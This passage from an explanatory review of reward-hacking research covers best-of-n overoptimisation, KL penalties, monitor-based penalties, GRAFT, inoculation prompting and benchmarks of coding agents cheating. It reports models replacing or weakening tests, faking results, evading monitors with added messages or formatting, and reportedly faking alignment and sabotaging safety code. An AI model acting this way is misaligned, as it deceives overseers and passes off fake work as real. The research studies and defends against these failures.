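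Whether such answers are "extreme" depends on what is measured. An answer that goes on far too long is extreme in length, much as 100 litres of solvent was extreme in volume in the workshop. The tornado answer is extreme only in its score and reads like an ordinary wrong answer. Best-of-n can't go far beyond what the starting model would say. If the model gives an answer with probability p, best-of-n selects it with probability at most np. With n = 1,000, an answer that the model would give once in a billion tries has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being selected.

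Reinforcement learning can go further than choosing among a model's answers, because it changes which answers the model is likely to give. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, training continued past the point where raising the learned score helped, and the average gold score fell. The runs produced nothing as extreme as a galaxy of tiny smiling faces, but these models could only write text, and the group judged them too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

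### Spending more computation on each answer

Developers can improve a model's answers without retraining it by generating more candidates and using a reward model or verifier to choose one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested this with a small Llama model and up to 512 candidates per question, on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, and the second is the accuracy at 512.

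| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

"Caution" applies pessimism to unusual answers, much as Conservative Q-Learning does to unfamiliar actions. The group trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on ordinary answers to GSM8K questions. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score. This greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error worked better still. The reward model evidently judged answers to those tasks poorly, so the results show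 what can go wrong with a weak reward model but don't establish how often it happens with the best ones.

A reward model can cause this decline even if it is right about nearly every answer. Suppose it ranks 95% of answers perfectly but puts worthless ones in the top 5% of places. An answer at rank u is worth u if it is below 0.95 and nothing if it is above. The average value of the chosen answer is then

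n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

This is 0.45 for a single answer, rises to 0.62 at n = 4 and falls to 0.07 at n = 50. At n = 50, there is a 92% chance that the candidates include a worthless answer, which is always chosen when present.

The value in this example has a single peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n never produces more than one turning point as n grows, though the true score may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The paper's HedgeTune method looks for the best n using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. Another option is to pick a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring ones a greater chance. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, this random selection, when well tuned, scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from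 around n = 50. Both methods need some true scores for tuning, which may be expensive to obtain.

A search can also score partial solutions and extend only the most promising ones, which gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that this kind of search at first beat unguided repeated sampling, but its advantage disappeared by about 16 samples. The problem was worse on difficult and unfamiliar questions, where help would be most useful. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-n as a search only one step deep and attributes the harm in both cases to selecting overestimated options.

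In image generation, the faults in the selected pictures depend on what the verifier scores. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) explains that a verifier for beauty may favour attractive pictures that leave out details from the prompt, while one for accuracy may favour pictures of lower visual quality. Guided search still beat random search in that work.

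### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

(average reward) − λ × KL,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers that the reward model learned to judge. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ), with all the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and the answer scores 2 points more than all the others. With λ = 1 its probability rises to about 7%, and with λ = 0.5 to about 36%.

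Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't make optimisation more efficient. At any given KL, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so adding it worked like stopping the training early. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

The safe distance also depends on how much people have taught the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the average true gain:

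gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise the limit on the gain. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would increase the logarithm to 11 nats and raise the limit by only 12%.

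The derivation assumes that answers have independent, normally distributed quality. To test it, the group repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best true score grew roughly with √log M. A formula using log M fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact √log M formula.

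### When the penalty fails

The penalty works only if large errors are rare enough. With λ = 0.5, a one-in-a-billion answer that scores 2 points above the rest remains very unlikely. If an error in the reward model instead puts that answer 12 points above the rest, its probability is multiplied by e²⁴, or about 26 billion, before rescaling. The ideal solution then gives that answer 96% of the time.

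*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analysed this by distinguishing light from heavy tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous values are rare but still matter. Suppose the chance that a random answer scores above t is 1/t². Answers that score above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million tries. A model that gives one of them once in a thousand tries gains about 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats from the original distribution. Scoring above a million once in 100,000 tries brings the same gain with even less divergence. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

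Almost all of this model's answers are the same as before, so their average quality barely changes however high the reward goes. The group calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing useful, not that it causes a disaster. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise average true quality indefinitely.

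Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, and the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A model that used the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model. These tests don't cover newer reward models, and they expect that some future rewards may have heavy-tailed errors. The theorem shows only that bad solutions exist, not that training would find them.

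Light-tailed errors alone don't make a reward model safe, because the result suggesting they do also assumes that the errors are independent of answer quality. A reward model that favors long answers violates this assumption if extra length eventually makes answers worse. Developers can rule out the failure caused by heavy-tailed errors by capping the reward, which limits how much any one error can raise an answer's score. However, a capped reward can still score a harmful answer above a harmless one.

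## Penalising the reward hacks that a monitor can see

Developers who notice a language model cheating during reinforcement learning can add a monitor, a program that reads each attempt and flags the ones it classifies as cheating. They subtract a penalty from the reward of every flagged attempt. The penalty is a patch to the reward, and in a small enough experiment researchers can count what replaces the cheating it removes.

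Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, ran this test on Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. They gave it arithmetic puzzles with three ways to cheat, only one of which a monitor could detect. Penalising the detectable kind of cheating eliminated it, but another kind rose from 1.6% to about 26% of attempts.

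### Three ways to cheat at a puzzle

The puzzles come from a training environment that *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced. The model has to reach a target by combining some numbers, using each exactly once. With 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, it could answer 44 + 19 + 35. It receives a file stating the puzzle and a file containing the test, and it returns both. Training rewards the model if its returned answer passes the returned test, so the model can edit everything its score depends on.

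The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that accepts anything or by deleting the check that each number appears exactly once. It can also change the puzzle, for instance by lowering the target to 60 and answering 44 − 19 + 35. The monitor in the experiment flagged every replaced test and nothing else.

Qwen3-8B was first trained on another model's solutions, a few of which cheated. After this training, and before reinforcement learning, it replaced the test in 2.0% of attempts, removed the check in 1.6% and changed the puzzle in 0.8%. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, it usually replaced the test. With the penalty, it never replaced the test but often removed the check, and the monitor flagged no cheating. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Ward and colleagues point out that a developer who compared the standard methods using only rewards and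 the monitor's flags would have chosen a model that cheated on 28% of attempts.

Removing the check is arguably the nearest substitute for replacing the test, since both involve editing the test file. But before the penalty existed, it was also twice as common as changing the puzzle, so training had more attempts at it to reinforce. The experiment can't show whether the outcome was due to similarity or to this higher initial frequency.

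### How a penalty replaces "actually" with "indeed"

The group also built six toy environments for a much smaller model, and one of them is simple enough to work through by hand. The model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns 1 point for a correct answer. The reward is deliberately flawed, because it adds 0.1 points for each of the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed", up to 0.3. The monitor flags the first three words but not "indeed", and the penalty is 10 points.

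| Answer | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The model learned to use both "actually" and "indeed" often without the penalty, and consistently used "indeed" with it. The penalty made "actually" the worst of the three answers, but even raising it to 1,000 points would not have made the plain answer the best, because the flawed bonus for "indeed" was still there.

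The training method magnifies even a bonus of 0.1. As in SocioHack, the program compares each attempt with the average for its group, but here it also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose "actually" has disappeared, and a group contains three plain answers and one with "indeed". The average reward is 1.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the answer with "indeed" gets a training signal of about +1.7 and each plain answer gets about −0.6. When the answers are otherwise equally good, even a tiny flaw in the reward can determine what the model learns.

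In all six environments, penalising the cheating that the monitor flagged left the model cheating mostly in ways the monitor missed. Filtering out the flagged attempts instead had the same effect. In a sorting task, for example, the monitor could recognise an unsorted copy of the list only if the copy was exact, so the model could avoid detection by adding commas. However, Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail, so their results show how a model switches to undetected cheating but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

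### A penalty that worked

Khalifa and colleagues had much more success with penalties on the same kind of puzzle. They used a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which cheated on 96% of puzzles after training without a penalty. An honest solution earned 1 point, a failed attempt earned 0, and a successful cheat earned 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked better. The penalised model also kept getting better at solving puzzles honestly, whereas written instructions not to edit the test made it much worse at this.

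The penalty covered only edited puzzle files, but it also reduced cheating on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. The model saw only a few of the tests for each problem, and it often cheated by writing code that returned the expected answers to those tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that involved cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset as the penalty increased. The original model had cheated in only 3% of such solutions on HumanEval, so the penalty did not remove the habit completely.

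The penalty with a partial monitor carried over less well. Models trained with it cheated on 39% of attempts at LeetCode problems, compared with about 12% before reinforcement learning and 63% after reinforcement learning without a penalty. These totals add up the kinds of cheating that Ward and colleagues report, and they cover all attempts, not just those that passed the visible tests. The three runs with the penalty varied widely.

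### Random misses and blind spots

Complete detection could explain the difference. Every cheat in Countdown-Code involves editing a file, so Khalifa and colleagues could catch all of them by comparing the returned files with the originals. But the two groups used different models, and neither compared a complete monitor with a partial one on the same model, so we can't tell from their results alone whether this explanation is right.

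Better evidence comes from experiments that kept the model and the loophole the same. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could cheat by writing its own function with that name. It discovered this loophole in every run, and afterwards it cheated on 79% of problems. A penalty based on perfect detection reduced that rate to about 0%.

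Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested more realistic monitors in a follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used a language model that judged the code and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. Most runs with these penalties still ended in cheating. They then simulated monitors by randomly reversing 10% or 30% of the correct labels. Penalties based on these labels worked at least as well as penalties from real monitors that were equally or more accurate.

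A monitor that misses cheats at random still reduces the average value of every kind of cheat. In this environment, passing the tests earned 3 points, working code earned another 0.5, and the penalty was 3. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats at random, a cheat is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time and the monitor wrongly flags it 10% of the time. It is then worth 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, so honest work scores higher on average.

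A different monitor might miss only the cheats that print a reassuring message. If one cheat in ten does this at first, this monitor also starts out catching 90% of cheats, but the rewards are very different.

| Attempt | Average reward with random misses | Average reward with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Cheat without a message | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cheat with a message | 0.8 | 3.5 |

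Training with the second monitor would favour cheats with a message, and the monitor's accuracy would fall as such cheats became more common. Wong and colleagues saw something similar with the language-model judge. The share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code was 5% without a monitor and 29% with one, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The cheat itself, overriding the test function, stayed the same. Each of these features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single trick explains the evasion. Three other judges not used in the training also became much less accurate on the resulting answers.

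Complete detection therefore probably explains much of the difference between the two Countdown-Code results, but a monitor can still work if it misses some cheats, as long as the model can't learn which ones. The probe also did much better when the group trained it on examples of this cheat.

The penalty also has to make cheating worth less than an honest attempt. With p = 0.25 in Countdown-Code, a cheat that is sure to work earns 0.75 points, while an honest model that solves 78% of puzzles averages 0.78. A model that solves only half of them would score higher by cheating, even though the monitor catches it every time. *hacktrace* (2026) reports a similar problem with Qwen3-8B, where a detected cheat could still outrank an honest failure. Cheating remained at 30–39% with the larger of two penalties, and at 53% or 81% with the smaller one, depending on the monitor. Easier problems also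 help, because they make an honest attempt worth more. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, every unmonitored run on hard problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% of those on easy ones.

### Confining cheating to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues instead propose GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which still rewards cheating that the monitor detects. It adds two small sets of parameters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to discard. If the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only the discard set; otherwise it changes both. The researchers also train the model with the discard set switched off, on separate problems where it can't cheat, so that the kept set learns to work alone. After training, they delete the discard set.

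Before the deletion, the Countdown-Code model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it cheated in any way in only 1.6% of attempts, less often than before reinforcement learning. On puzzles where it could not cheat, its success rate had risen by 16 to 19 percentage points from about 60%. A version that updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted one still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the routing was essential.

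GRAFT changes what the remaining parameters learn and leaves the reward alone. The monitor never affects the score, so an undetected cheat has no advantage over a detected one. In the puzzle experiment, the other kinds of cheating didn't emerge even before the deletion, presumably because the model could already earn full marks by replacing the test. The penalty had removed that competing way to earn full marks.

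The method can still fail if what the discard set learns from visible cheats doesn't extend to hidden ones. When Ward and colleagues swapped the words that the monitor could and couldn't detect in a toy addition task, the model cheated about 60% of the time after the discard set was deleted. In a version of the sorting task, the model learned to cheat on everything, so there were no honest attempts for training to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest sorting worthwhile.

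The group also tried GRAFT on Qwen3-32B, using recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. On 99 new tasks with an explicit instruction to cheat, the resulting model never cheated, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30%. Each method had a single training run. Without the instruction, most methods produced so little cheating that the test could hardly distinguish them.

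### Asking for the cheating during training

Inoculation prompting is a simpler way to separate cheating from the rest of what a model learns. Developers tell the model to cheat during training, then leave out that instruction when they deploy the model. They hope the model learns to cheat only when asked. This method also changes what the model learns without correcting the reward.

The results of inoculation vary widely. With an instruction that described the Countdown-Code loophole, Khalifa and colleagues saw nearly 100% cheating during training and almost none after they removed the instruction, though honest performance suffered early in training and only partly recovered. Ward and colleagues found that inoculation reduced cheating less than GRAFT did when every puzzle allowed cheating, but worked equally well when only half did. In *Steering RL Training*, some runs ended with little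 cheating and others with a lot. The instruction that protected best named the exact loophole, but it also harmed coding performance most. Developers can only name a loophole they already know about, so such an instruction has the same weakness as a patch.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes another way to change what a model learns, by adding a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions about the words of the prompt close to those of the starting model but leaves its answers free to change. With this penalty, cheating stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

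### Repairing the environment or the examples

Developers can also remove the flaw in the environment that makes the hack possible. In *Steering RL Training*, the model cheated on about 0% of problems after training in an environment that didn't let it replace the test function. For puzzles like those in Countdown-Code, developers could make the test file read-only. This changes the reward itself, because editing the test no longer earns anything, and it covers every possible edit without developers having to list them.

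But a repair leaves any other flaws in place. Ward and colleagues took a model that had learned to cheat on the puzzles and gave it LeetCode problems with visible tests it couldn't edit. It wrote the expected answers into its code on about 41% of attempts, compared with 12% for the model before reinforcement learning. Making the tests read-only stopped the model from changing them, but to stop it from writing in the answers, the environment would also have to grade the code on tests the model hasn't seen.

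Khalifa and colleagues fixed the training examples instead. About 1.2% of the solutions their model had learned from contained cheating, because the stronger model that wrote them sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. When the group removed those examples, the model hardly cheated during reinforcement learning, even though it could still edit the puzzle files. It solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, the best result of any method they tried. Cleaning the examples makes the model less likely to try cheating, so reinforcement learning has less cheating to strengthen. This isn't enough for every model, since two of the eight the group tested learned to cheat without seeing any such examples.

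### An auditor that trains against a cheat

A monitor may have fewer blind spots if its developers search for them before using it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two systems together. The Hacker is a language model that looks for answers that a reward model overrates, and the Auditor learns to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker also gets a higher reward for answers that the Auditor accepts, so the Auditor trains on attempts to evade it.

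The group then uses the Auditor while training a separate model. They multiply each answer's reward by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine and γ controls the severity of the penalty. With γ = 3, an answer rated 0.9 keeps 73% of its reward, while one rated 0.2 keeps less than 1%.

On a coding task with Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the share of answers that cheated from 56.9% to 18.4% and slightly raised the share of problems solved. The share that cheated was still well above the 3.8% before reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's examples reduced it only to 32.3%. Beigi and colleagues call such retraining a one-time fix that a model can eventually get round. But they also freeze the Auditor before the last stage, so it can't learn from new tricks the final model finds. Their method is still a patch on the reward, though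 it covers far more than a list of known cheats would.

### What developers report

It is harder to tell how often cheating returns after it is patched when AI companies train their own products. Ward and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic reports on models released from 2024 to 2026, all of which showed reward hacking. The problem has clearly persisted, but new models train in new environments with new flaws, so these reports don't show that a particular hack came back after a fix.

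Anthropic's study of November 2025, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, was mainly about how cheating spreads to other behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues summarise its finding that Claude models which learned to cheat on coding tasks later pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety code. According to *Steering RL Training*, penalties based on perfect detection and inoculation prompting each limited this spread. The inoculation results didn't cover whether the models still cheated on coding tasks after the inoculation prompt was removed.

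Ward and colleagues cite cases in which models trained against a judge learned to impersonate it, or to cheat too subtly for it to notice. Wong and colleagues note that OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for what it writes in its visible reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing without stopping the cheating.

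## Coding agents told in plain words not to cheat

Monitors, penalties and repaired test files all change how a model trains. When a model understands English, it seems easier for developers to just tell it not to cheat. Critics of the argument about goal specifications have said more broadly for years that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to know what its makers meant.

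### The case that a clever machine would understand

Much of this debate is about machines that grant wishes. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about futures its owner scores highly. The owner's mother is inside a burning building, so he wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the device throws her out of it. The device has a built-in patch, an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the owner presses it gets a hugely negative score. A burning beam crushes him before he can reach the button, so the penalty never applies.

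Richard Loosemore objected to such stories much as Hibbard had objected to the smiley faces. He argued that a machine that couldn't tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would misunderstand too much else to become powerful.

Davis (2014) makes a similar argument in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be a master manipulator, and Davis points out that a manipulator needs a good grasp of what people consider moral. He saw no technical difficulty in getting an AI with that grasp to follow human morality. He suggests choosing some admirable people who are now dead and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The AI can't change the preferences of dead people, and Hibbard wanted to judge outcomes by people the machine hadn't altered for the same reason. Davis meant this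 only as a minimum standard that would rule out exterminating or enslaving us.

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen reaches a more cautious conclusion, starting from the vagueness of an instruction such as "maximise paperclips". It doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because all the paper and people have become clips. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn its goal. Petersen argues that it would do this by looking for the version of the goal that fits best with all its other beliefs and goals.

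Petersen next argues that a machine that can duplicate and rewrite itself would not distinguish sharply between its own future plans and those of its successors. By the same reasoning, the machine is a successor of its designers, so their intentions help determine its goal. They wanted paperclips that people could use, so the machine would make useful ones. Petersen extends the argument from paperclips to ethics because the designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way.

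Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He accepted that his argument fails if a goal is simple enough to specify in full, such as making as many paperclips of one exact alloy, shape and size as possible.

### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave Loosemore the same answer Bostrom gives to such objections, that a machine can know what its makers meant without being motivated to do it. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, explains that people often misread this reply as a prediction that the machine will disobey. Bensinger's genie cares very much about the goal its programmers wrote, but not about what they meant by it.

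Bensinger's main reason was that programmers have to write the goal while the machine is still too simple to understand them. By the time it does understand, it already has a goal, and that goal gives it no reason to adopt a better one. The programmers could try adding "when you understand our real values, switch to those", but they would have to write that in terms the simple machine could use. Davis's instruction has the same weakness, since it helps only if the AI already follows English sentences as people mean them.

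A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes gives a human example. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. The comparison is loose, since natural selection doesn't really intend anything. But it is still a problem for Petersen, because we understand the process that gave us our goals and feel no obligation to pursue what it selected for.

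Barnett thinks GPT-4 should have changed some minds at MIRI. He agrees that its researchers never predicted an AI that failed to understand human values, but he argues that they described two difficulties. The first was to produce a function that could rate any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would, and the second was to make a machine care about it. In his view, GPT-4 goes a long way towards solving the first, because anybody can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. It also generally does what people intend instead of what they literally say. Soares had called the flooded workshop a "pretty realistic" picture of AI, but Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

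Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model reality accurately. Barnett quotes another reply, in which one of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to become this good at language before it could match humans at science.

That concession undermines the argument from timing. As *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out, today's systems first train on vast amounts of human writing, so they need some idea of "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early. Developers can therefore give them goals in words they already understand. The essay adds that a system can understand these words without being motivated by them, so Bensinger's distinction still holds, though his main reason for expecting trouble looks weaker.

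Barnett also accepts a function that judges only as well as an average human. This seems reasonable for a machine that carries out a single request, but less so for one that searches for whatever the function rates highest. A long search can find the function's rare mistakes, as it can with reward models.

### Three explanations for a broken instruction

Suppose you ask a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and it fakes the result. It may have misread you and thought that passing the tests by any means was the job. Or it may have understood you and ignored what you wanted. One possible reason for ignoring you is that earlier training rewarded it for passing tests so often that it now favours the score, even when it could explain why you would object. Unlike the other explanations, this one also predicts how training affects the agent's behaviour.

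| Explanation | After a clearer instruction | On a harder task | After more training on scored tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Cheating almost stops | Little change | Less cheating, if understanding improves |
| Ignoring the request | Some cheating continues | Possibly more cheating | No particular change |
| Learned preference for the score | Some cheating continues | More cheating | More cheating |

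The first column needs careful interpretation. If an explicit ban on cheating lowers the number of faked results from 50 in 100 to 20, unclear instructions can't explain the remaining 20. The 30 that were prevented may have been due to misunderstanding, or the agent may have understood from the start and taken the request more seriously once it was explicit.

### How often agents cheat

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a report on cheating in realistic software tasks. It focused on OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning also detected many cases of cheating.

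*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested o3 and four other models in adapted versions of a METR task, a chess game and two shutdown scenarios. o3 cheated by far the most, often even when instructed not to. Claude 3.7 cheated more than both the older Claude 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4. A single language model with one prompt judged all the results, so small differences are unreliable.

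These cases show that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is. A METR report describes models that exploited visible tests or the evaluation software. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats that report as a set of examples from particular tasks, not as an estimate of how often leading models in general do this.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured the same models in eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one coding task, the model must complete several small jobs, but the file describing one of them is empty. According to the prompt, a loose check will look only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the checking program and then wrote a summary of an article that didn't exist.

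Two other settings use programming problems in which one test expects a wrong output, so a correct program can't pass them all. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, relies on a similar conflict between the tests and the stated task. Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy independently built their version, which gives the model three attempts and counts a program that passes every test as cheating.

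In one test outside coding, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service assistant has to end every conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. Its cheating score is how much more often it leaves out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. If it leaves out the link in 30% of angry conversations and 10% of friendly ones, its score is 20%.

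Every leading model tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and the two Claude models had the lowest.

Misreading can't easily explain the missing links, because the instruction to include one is clear and the model follows it with friendly customers. It could explain some of the multiple-choice results. In one of those settings, the prompt includes a statement that a particular wrong answer will earn the most points, and a model might reasonably take this as a hint about what the user wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings may be ambiguous in this way, but they point out that at least one model rarely cheated in most settings, so the intended behaviour was clear enough for some models to find.

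### What a clearer instruction changes

The group then tried two changes to the prompt. One gave the model an honest alternative to cheating on an impossible task, such as skipping it. With this option, cheating on the empty-file task fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. Many of the invented answers had evidently come from models that had no approved way to report failure. The option helped less with the faulty programming tests. Across the three impossible tasks, it greatly reduced cheating by models from OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, but other models cheated about as much as before or slightly more.

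The other change was a direct ban on the exact form of cheating the setting made possible. The ban lowered the average cheating rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely cheated before. Cheating fell almost to zero in the sales task but much less on the programming problems, even though the ban covered writing code aimed at particular tests.

A plain instruction can work very well, and a model that stops recording false sales when told to has interpreted the instruction as intended. The programming results differ because the ban there leaves little doubt about what the user wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also warn that their bans were unusually specific and that bans in real products would probably work less well. As with inoculation prompts, developers can name only the exploits they know about.

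All six models tested at both a low and a high reasoning setting cheated more at the high one, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The opposite would be expected if agents cheated because they hadn't thought carefully about the request. The effect also varied by task. In the sales task, extra reasoning made the Claude models cheat less and o3 cheat more.

### Games with the answer in a file

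Judging whether a model has cheated usually requires a person or another model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such a judge by adding a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle and planting ways to cheat in its files. A program automatically records when a model uses one. In single-player games, the model can open a file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

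The group tried three kinds of prompt on five models. The first gave only the rules of the game, the second added an instruction to follow them, and the third explicitly forbade hacking and unintended behaviour. The rate of cheating fell with each prompt, but even the third didn't reduce it to zero.

The results for the first prompt are hard to interpret. The program counts opening the solution file as cheating, whatever the model does next, and a model allowed to read files might open it while exploring. Cheating despite the explicit ban is better evidence that models sometimes ignore instructions they have understood.

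For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily as the group made the games harder. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which lowers the chance of winning honestly but doesn't make the rules harder to understand. The result therefore fits a preference for winning better than it fits misreading.

Some prompts offered the models a reward for winning and punishment for losing, and others warned that they would be replaced if they failed. These prompts had little effect on cheating overall, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under them. A model calculating how to maximise its reward should have cheated more, so learned habits may explain the behaviour better than deliberate calculation.

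The group also compared 12 models on 21 games. The next table gives results for six of the models. Each figure is the share of three-game runs in which the model cheated at least once.

| Model | Opened the solution | Exploited a bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Inserted text for the opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
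| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| All 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

Even the model with the highest average used no planted shortcut in most of its runs. Seven of the 12 models never inserted text for their opponent, the most aggressive of the four shortcuts. No single figure describes how honest a model is, since Gemini exploited bugs least often but interfered with its opponent most often. The bug figures come from only five games with five runs each, so one run changes a model's result by about four percentage points.

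Roth and colleagues call cheating "addictive" because a model that had cheated once in a series of ten Wordle games almost always did so again. A simpler explanation is that the model remembers earlier games, so once it has found the file with the answer, it doesn't have to look for the file again.

### Training that rewards disobedience

If the third explanation is right, training on scored tasks should increase cheating. To test this, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with later versions of the same models that had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later version cheated more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. Averaged over the models, the cheating rate rose by 43% in the settings without coding and by 301% in those with coding. The later versions had trained largely on mathematics and programming problems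 that a computer can check, so the larger rise in coding is what we would expect if they had learned to prefer a high score.

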